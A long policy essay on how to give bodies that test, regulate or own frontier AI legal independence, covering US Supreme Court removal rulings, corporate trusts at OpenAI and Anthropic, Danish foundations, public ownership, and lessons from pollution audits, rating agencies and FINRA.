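### The intelligence director's task force

On 4 October Trump announced a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, the *Washington Examiner* reported. Five days later the force said that AI developers must report security incidents involving their models. This was a change for Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements.

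Clayton's office coordinates the American intelligence agencies, and he serves at the president's pleasure. Those agencies are worth involving because they know a great deal about foreign hackers and can study dangerous capabilities that CAISSI lacks the money or clearances to examine. But they keep most of their work secret. The US road safety agency, by contrast, publishes its crash test results, so buyers and rival engineers can use them. If an intelligence official receives the reports on AI incidents, the public may never learn what happened or whether the government treated every company alike.

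## What legal protection can an AI body be given?

Until June 2026, Congress could have protected the US government's AI testing centre in the standard way, by moving it from the Commerce Department to an independent commission with members from both parties whom the president could dismiss only for cause. On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not give an agency's heads this protection from dismissal if the agency exercises executive power, roughly the power to carry out the law. In a second case that day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. An American AI body would probably not qualify for that exception, so it would need other legal protection.

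### The end of for-cause removal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allows a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

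Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Franklin Roosevelt could not fire another FTC commissioner without cause. The justices reasoned that the FTC mostly assisted Congress and the courts, for example by writing reports and recommending remedies, so its commissioners did not exercise the president's power.

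Six of the nine Supreme Court justices overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out all the laws alone, so other officials use that power on his behalf. Roberts argued that the president must be able to dismiss these officials, because otherwise voters could not fairly hold him responsible for what they do.

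The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings and sues in federal court. The majority counted all of these powers as executive. Under its broad test, an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A commission that licensed frontier models or fined their developers would clearly meet that test.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on the president's power to remove officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling to create agencies. She thought elected politicians were better placed than judges to weigh a president's control against stability and impartiality.

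Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but saw a danger in the result. Congress had given these agencies wide powers to write rules and judge cases, perhaps only because the president did not control them. Now he does, and Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take the powers back over his veto. Legislators designing a federal AI regulator should therefore assume that any power they give it will belong to whoever is president.

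### The exception for the Federal Reserve

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep Fed governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority held that before dismissing her, Trump had to give her some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. His social media post saying she must resign did not meet that standard. The majority also required a fairly serious cause for dismissal but left open whether the mortgage allegations against her would be enough.

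Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, also upheld the governors' protection under the Constitution, for historical reasons. In 1791 the first Congress chartered a national bank whose private stockholders chose the directors. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit. When Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. In Roberts's view, the Fed continues this tradition.

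Justice Clarence Thomas thought the comparison between the Fed and the early banks was weak. He wrote that those banks could not regulate anyone and that the Fed's main architect had wanted to copy Germany's central bank. He was the only justice to conclude that the Fed's governors must be removable at will.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the government had not challenged the governors' protection, so neither side had argued the point. She also saw a "serious tension" with the FTC ruling. The Fed regulates banks and can seek penalties from them of up to $1 million a day, so it too acts against private parties. Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The majority did not really answer her. Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception, saying that doubt about the Fed's status could cause economic turmoil.

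A new AI body would struggle to use either argument. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that judges may look for founding-era precedents when they consider other agencies. Nothing from the 1790s closely resembles an AI laboratory. Congress also could not safely rely on the exception by putting the Fed in charge of AI, because the Supreme Court declined to say that the Fed could take on new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

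### How much did the old rule protect?

Gorsuch argued that "independent" agencies had never been truly independent, because politicians chose their members and had many other ways to influence them. Sotomayor partly agreed, noting that presidents often name the chair and influence the budget, and that the FTC's priorities had changed with each administration. Older evidence from Barkow and from Hanretty and Koop also supports this view. New presidents usually gained a majority on commissions within two years, and European governments seldom needed to fire anyone. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had no removal protection in its statute, yet it generally kept its independence.

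But dismissals may have been rare partly because the law forbade them. Sotomayor also argued that other safeguards depend on the rule. A law that reserves seats for both parties achieves little if the president can fire every member from the other party and leave the seats empty. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans. A president could use the same method to reduce a commission to its chair alone.

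The reply seems stronger to the extent that a minority member's job is to inform the public. A lone Democrat or Republican on an AI testing board could not stop the majority from clearing a dangerous model, but could publish a dissent explaining the evidence. Under the old rule, a president who won a majority on the board still had to put up with such dissents.

Congress still has some substitutes for removal protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It can require a minimum number of members (a quorum) for an agency to act, or a supermajority for important decisions. The Senate can also refuse to confirm replacements. These measures make it harder for an agency to act, so they help only if inaction is safe.

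Requiring a supermajority vote would often help protect a body that holds model weights. Congress could require five of seven members to approve any transfer of the weights, so a president who fired the objectors would also have to get their successors through the Senate. The same rule could backfire for a body that tests models, because a president could stop it from publishing a warning by firing members. In January 2025 Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which left it without a quorum for most of the year.

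### Would research count as executive power?

The FTC ruling leaves one way to give a public AI laboratory legal independence. The Supreme Court said an agency with no executive power need not follow the removal rule, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Roberts noted that Congress has chartered the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University, which are not considered part of the executive branch. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

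A body that did research, held a model and published its findings could argue that it resembled Georgetown more than the FTC. No court has tested the argument for an AI body, and it would become weaker as the body gained more to do:

- Publishing research or test results is the safest activity, because it orders nobody to do anything.
- Lending compute or giving people access to a model also involves no orders. But officials who decide who qualifies under a statute are applying the law, and a judge might call that executive.
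- Demanding that a company hand over its model for testing is riskier. Congress may use investigators to inform itself, but the Court also cited the FTC's investigations of businesses when it described the agency's enforcement work.
- Licensing models, fining developers or blocking a release would almost certainly be executive.

In her dissent, Sotomayor predicts that the ruling will reach even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone. Her prediction isn't binding, and a dissenter has a reason to stress how far a ruling might go. Still, the example is relevant because an AI testing board might do similar work.

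The earlier case of the US Institute of Peace is also discouraging. Congress created the institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation to study and mediate conflicts abroad. Trump dismissed most of its board in March 2025. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals panel suspended her decision in June, reasoning that the institute's work abroad involved the president's power over foreign affairs. An AI laboratory that worked with foreign governments or the armed forces could face the same argument, even if it had no regulatory role.

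Congress could instead put a testing body in its own branch, beside its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves a fifteen-year term. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so another agency would have to act on the testers' findings. Congress could also close the body by ending its funding, as it did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science.

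Even this form has some legal uncertainty. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to remove Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court has let her stay for now without ruling on the legal questions.

### Nonprofits, corporations, contractors and states

The president cannot dismiss the leaders of a private nonprofit. Congress can give such a body a public task through a charter, as it did in 1863 with the National Academy of Sciences. The academy elects its own members and must investigate scientific questions when a federal department asks. But it gets much of its income from federal contracts, and Congress can amend its charter.

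Private charters have had some protection from the states since 1819, when the Supreme Court ruled that Dartmouth College's charter was a contract that New Hampshire could not rewrite. The state had enlarged the college's board and let the governor fill the new seats, much as Sweden later took over the boards of its research foundations. But the constitutional rule against rewriting charters does not bind Congress, and many later charters reserved the state's right to amend them.

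Congress could also create a corporation of its own. The main test of whether such a corporation is part of the government comes from a dispute over a billboard. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to display an artist's political advertisement in a New York station. The artist, Michael Lebron, said this violated his right to free speech, while Amtrak pointed to a statute saying that it was not a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court decided that Congress could not settle the matter with a label. For purposes of constitutional rights, a corporation belongs to the government if:

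1. the government created it by special law,
2. it did so to further governmental aims, and
3. it keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

A second Amtrak case, in 2015, concerned a law that let the railway help write punctuality standards affecting the freight companies whose tracks it used. The Court again treated Amtrak as governmental, citing the government's control over its board and operations. In 2016, an appeals court struck down the arrangement because it let a self-interested company regulate its competitors. A public AI company that wrote safety standards for OpenAI and Anthropic would be open to the same challenge.

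Under the Lebron test, an AI body is probably part of the government if federal officials appoint most of its directors. It would then have difficulty claiming free speech rights against the president and might not be able to protect its directors from dismissal. If federal officials appoint only a minority, the body has a much better claim to be private, but it could not exercise government power on its own. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting had features of both, since its statute said it was not an agency but the president appointed its whole board.

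If a university or nonprofit runs a contractor, the contractor is clearly private and the president cannot fire its staff. But the government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that officials may not end a contractor's work to punish it for speaking on public matters. That ruling helps a contractor only if it can prove the motive, and most officials will leave less evidence than the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

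The federal removal rule does not apply to state governments, so a state body is more promising than it may seem. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, asked for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to be housed within the University of California if possible. The plan is due by 1 January 2027 if the legislature funds the work. The state constitution puts the university under regents, most of whom serve twelve-year terms, and sharply limits the legislature's power to interfere. Changing these provisions would require voters' approval.

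CalCompute would therefore start with stronger legal protection against its own state government than Congress can probably give a federal regulator against the president. It would still be exposed to politics, because the governor appoints most regents. The federal government could also pressure it through funding or export controls. In the summer of 2025, federal agencies suspended about $584 million in grants to the university's Los Angeles campus. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case, ordered most of them restored.

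### What other systems can entrench

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary law. The table compares the main options for an AI body.

| Where the protection sits | What it would take to remove it |
|---|---|
| UK Act of Parliament | A simple majority in the House of Commons; the House of Lords can usually only delay the change |
| EU regulation | A proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and 55% of member states with 65% of the population |
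| EU treaty article | The agreement of every member state |
| German constitution, as the Constitutional Court interprets it | Two-thirds of both chambers, or a new interpretation by the court |

Britain can give an AI body protections that the American Constitution forbids, but it cannot make them permanent. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, is a useful model. The finance minister needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the Office's leading members. In 1926, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that gave the Senate a similar veto over dismissals. AISI has no such protection, but a statute could provide it.

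A later Parliament could still repeal that statute, whatever its terms. Under a 2011 act, MPs could call an early election only by a two-thirds vote, unless the government lost a vote of confidence. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed to get two-thirds, so it introduced a short bill that needed only a simple majority, and the election went ahead. An act that required two-thirds of MPs to approve changes to an AI institute would have the same weakness.

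The EU's AI Office has little formal independence because it is part of the European Commission. The EU could create a separate agency by regulation, which no single country could undo. But EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can give to an agency that the treaties do not mention, so a strong AI regulator might need its own treaty article. Every member state would have to ratify it, and a reluctant government could hold out for concessions.

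Treaty protection can also apply to national bodies. The EU treaties require independent supervision of data protection. Hungary abolished its data protection commissioner's office at the end of 2011, almost three years before his term was due to end, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 2014. The ruling suggests that a government can't safely avoid a ban on dismissing an institution's head by replacing the institution, but it came too late for the commissioner to get his job back.

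Germany's broadcasting rulings show that a constitutional court can protect even a public institution's income. The court normally denies constitutional rights to public bodies, but it makes exceptions for broadcasters and universities. A public AI laboratory at a German university could therefore invoke the freedom of research against a minister who tried to direct its work. An AI regulator would have a much weaker claim, because German constitutional law generally requires officials who exercise public power to answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. The reasons for this rule are much like those Roberts gave in the FTC case.

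This protection is only as secure as the court. Until December 2024, an ordinary majority in Germany's parliament could have changed the number of judges or the length of their terms. German politicians then wrote both into the constitution, having watched governments in Hungary and Poland take control of their constitutional courts.

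## Can a company be bound to hold AI for the public?

Companies already hold almost all frontier models, so one alternative to founding a public AI body is to bind a company to a public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this. At each company, a separate body responsible for protecting the company's mission can choose all or most of the company's directors.

### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

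OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and were supposed to put the mission ahead of profit.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale would have let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

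The directors had all the legal power they needed, but much of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could have left for Microsoft. The board had also barely explained its decision, and a later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) identifies another weakness. OpenAI's board learned about dangerous models from an internal safety group whose members were appointed by the chief executive and had no protection from dismissal. Caputo wanted the members to have secure jobs, board-approved appointments, and money that did not depend on the company's growth. The Supreme Court has since denied most federal regulators this kind of job protection, but a company can still write it into its own rules.

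### The 2025 settlement

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year on her review. According to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, she checked that profit would not dilute the safety mission, that the nonprofit would keep control, and that the nonprofit would be treated fairly in the deal.

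Both states said in October 2025 that they would not object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also accepted several conditions:

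- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can demand safeguards or stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on its board.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
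- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes in governance.

AISI doesn't have the power to stop a release. Most of the people who do have it at OpenAI would also have to answer for the company's results, because nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's current board. Altman selected that board, according to Harvard law professor Jesse Fried in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Stopping an important model could also shrink the Foundation's funds, which are heavily invested in OpenAI.

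Outsiders can do little to enforce the arrangement. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion, but a jury found that he had sued too late and a judge dismissed the case in May 2026. The attorneys general can still act, but they can also relax the conditions. If OpenAI's structure puts off investors when it goes public, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so. OpenAI filed confidential papers to go public in June, though it had not decided when to go ahead (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

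### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, for one-year terms. In late October 2026 one seat was empty, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other four trustees:

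- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its appointees first became a majority in April 2026, but by early October one of the four seats was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied vote. The trust's three directors therefore could not outvote the other three, two of whom were the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trust can lose its majority through a vacancy, without any change to the rules.

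Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November. The share sale left it with about $117 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
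| A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders keep their 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues, even if they give away most of their shares, as they have pledged to do. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

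*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust acts mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. It doesn't set strategy or manage the business. Choosing directors is a substantial power because they can replace a chief executive, but it works slowly. If a dangerous model were about to be released, the trustees would depend on the directors they had already chosen.

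Other people can also overrule the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end it and remove its directors. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the companies' safety promises, complained that the trust might therefore be unable to do anything shareholders disliked, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He expects the founders to run Anthropic at first, and the trust to take over once enough of them leave. He also thinks the trustees look better suited to overseeing a company than to judging AI safety.

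The listing has therefore made Anthropic safer from outside investors and more dependent on its seven founders. They may protect the mission very well, but nobody outside the company chose them, and their interests differ from the public's. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares.

The public has little legal power over either company. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing makes it easier for a wealthy critic to sue, but directors have wide discretion over how to balance profit and purpose.

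### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

Gioino reports that Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think the investors' old power to end the trust was an advantage, because guardians who know investors can remove them will push the company towards its mission but avoid doing the company enormous damage.

One warning example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

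Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman kept his job and the directors who distrusted him lost their seats. But guardians whom investors can remove are least useful when a safety measure would be very expensive, which is when the public would most need them.

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have let guardians of a mission overrule investors. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the idea is bad or these companies carried it out badly.

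### Danish foundations

Denmark has much more experience with a related arrangement. Charitable foundations there often control large companies permanently, usually because the founder gave the foundation most of the voting shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the capital but about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Foundations also control Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk.

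*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than comparable firms. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) had earlier found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. An owner that cannot sell out and has no personal fortune at stake does not seem to make a company inefficient.

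The evidence on conduct is thinner. Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found that foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid employees better and kept them longer. But in 2023, Britain's drug industry association suspended Novo Nordisk, which is foundation-owned, for two years after it sponsored training for health professionals without making its role clear.

Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned companies and found better financial results where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. Distance could help a foundation judge managers more objectively, or successful companies may need less supervision, so their foundations keep more distance. If distance helps, the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its company is a weakness.

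Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can use its control of a company. In October 2025, after the share price had fallen steeply, the chair and six other directors announced they would leave because they could not agree with the Foundation about the board's future. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over the company's board. Staff did not force a reversal, as they had at OpenAI. But the Foundation wanted faster commercial change, so its success is weak evidence that it could impose an expensive safety measure.

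These companies also differ from AI developers in ways that probably make foundation ownership look more effective than it would be for AI. A founder is more likely to endow a foundation with a healthy company than with a failing one, so foundation-owned companies may have been stronger from the start. Danish foundations have kept control partly because their companies could fund their growth from profits, whereas Anthropic has needed huge sums from outside investors. No study has tested whether a foundation can protect a company from its own government, since governments have had little reason to seize companies such as breweries.

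### Public ownership and worldwide shareholding

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government own half of each large AI company. Some Trump administration officials had also talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or a portion of their profits, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

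Half of Anthropic alone would have been worth roughly $700 billion at its offer price. If AI replaces much human labour, a stake like this would give citizens a share of the profits and leave private investors with less of the money and fewer of the votes.

Adam Thierer, in the R Street essay, objects that officials would start choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, harming competition and free speech. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government with so much invested would have a reason never to let the companies fail. It would also lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a profitable model.

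A large stake in a company does not have to give ministers control. Norway's oil fund, which invests for future generations, cannot hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. Congress could similarly take non-voting shares and pay the dividends to citizens. If the shares carried votes, a president might direct how they were cast, and the Supreme Court's FTC ruling makes it doubtful that Congress could protect the managers of a US fund from dismissal.

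The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to spread ownership across the world. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he describes a model in which companies build very advanced AI under their host government's regulation, and people, funds and governments everywhere can buy shares. The model uses existing company law and stock markets, and it needs no treaty or enormous public budget. Bostrom also sees a kind of double veto in it, because a risky project would need the consent of both the company and its host government, while a project in a government laboratory would need only the government's consent.

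Critics object that the model would reward founders and early investors who, in their view, have made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains more heavily. A bigger problem is that people without savings cannot buy shares, so most of the world's poor would depend on their governments or pension funds to invest for them.

Anthropic's listing also shows that many people can own a company without controlling it. Foreigners can now buy its shares, but ordinary shareholders can never outvote the founders. Even with full voting rights, millions of small investors would struggle to act together, and large funds would cast many of their votes.

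### Which captor does each design address?

| Design | Pressure it mainly addresses | Who could still capture the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Foundation | Investors who want profit before safety | Management, through overlapping boards; the federal government |
| Anthropic's trust and founders' share | Outside investors and hostile takeovers | The founders; the federal government |
| Danish-style foundation | Takeovers and short-term investors | The foundation's own trustees; the state |
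| Federal stake with votes | Private owners | Whoever controls the federal government |
| Open Global Investment | Any single private or foreign owner | The host government; management, if shareholders are scattered |

None of these designs does much to limit the influence of chip suppliers. Google put about $10 billion into Anthropic at the listing. Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and has offered to help finance the rent, put in about $1 billion. Both could influence Anthropic even without votes, because it would struggle to run its models without suppliers like them.

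None of these designs can stop a determined government either. A trust can choose directors who would refuse an improper demand, but an export order binds the company no matter who sits on its board. Shareholders around the world might lobby their own governments to protest, and a treaty might promise them compensation, but the data centres would still be on the host government's territory.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026, but the trust's appointees did not become a majority of the board until April, so the refusal is better evidence about the company's leaders than about the trust. Protection from investors could still help a little in a dispute like that, because shareholders who feared losing government contracts would find it harder to make the company give in. It would not help if the founders themselves sided with the government. The trust's directors would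 then have to dismiss the chief executive and keep the decision from being reversed, as OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023.

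## Who should pay and appoint the testers of frontier AI?

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust still learn about dangerous models mostly from their companies' own staff. An outside tester can check what the staff report, but only if neither the company nor the government can dictate the findings. In most kinds of inspection, the company being inspected picks and pays its inspector. An experiment with factories in India measured the effect of this arrangement.

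### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a certified firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state pollution board. No firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors can lose their licences for false reports.

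But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The trial ran for two years and made four changes:

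1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

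The colleges also checked some factories that had stayed in the old system, without telling the auditors. At these factories, 29% of audit readings falsely put the factory within the legal limit, often only just within it. Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. About six months after the last audits, pollution from factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than from those in the old one, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, had improved most.

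In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported higher pollution at factories that did not pay them, so the main problem with the old system was its incentives, not a few dishonest firms.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers if auditors were not randomly assigned. The pollution board made random assignment a rule in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

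Random assignment and pooled pay would be easy to copy for AI, but back-checks would be harder. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same instruments. Frontier models have no equivalent, because the science of testing them is unsettled and developers keep changing them between tests (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Two honest testers could easily disagree about a model, and if their pay depended on agreement, they might learn to copy each other's methods, including the mistakes.

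### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could take their business to whichever agency gave the most generous ratings. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis.

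Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money influenced the agencies' ratings, though the agencies may also have shared everyone else's optimism about house prices. One study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that borrowers paid and an agency that investors paid, and found a wider gap where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. The other found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored old ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers.

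In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and borrowers still choose their agencies. AI developers will probably resist losing the power to choose their auditors, so it would be easier to take it away before a market in AI audits develops.

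### How FINRA works

American brokerage firms pay fees to fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that polices its own members under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them, while the SEC reviews its rules and decisions.

Public governors outnumber industry ones on FINRA's board. A good reason for this is that Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. But Nguyen and colleagues report a worry that public governors can acquire conflicts of interest over time, and that a board can come to favour the industry without breaking the rule that public governors must outnumber industry ones.

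The SEC's role has grown a great deal since the 1930s, when its chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to stay in the background but be ready to intervene. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes how Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after self-regulation had left gaps. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion could put the firm out of business.

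Frazier argues that a private body with the power to keep an AI model off the market would need close government supervision to satisfy the Constitution, but that close supervision would bring back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid. Supervision also gives the president influence, since he can dismiss the commissioners of the SEC, which oversees FINRA. FINRA's structure therefore gives it some independence from the firms that fund it but very little from the White House.

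### A standards body without a supervisor

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on FINRA. Companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also slow the industry if necessary.

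Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of compute. His point about cost is fair, since companies offer staff far more than AISI does. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

The government then dropped out. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first (李佳, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

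By late September the three companies were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would have no government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The companies had not decided what enforcement powers it would have, who its members would be or whether it would run tests itself.

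This plan keeps FINRA's industry funding but drops the SEC's oversight, so nobody outside the industry could overrule the new body. The companies would also be setting up the body that certifies their own auditors. It could still do some good, because common rules for incident reports would be better than none, and a voluntary body can start sooner than one that has to wait for Congress.

Smaller companies also worry that the authority's founders would use it against them. In September Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in making this accusation, but it is consistent with Stigler's prediction that established firms would use regulation to keep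 out rivals. The authority would decide which models needed testing, so its founders could set the threshold where it hurt a competitor most.

### Other ways to divide the work

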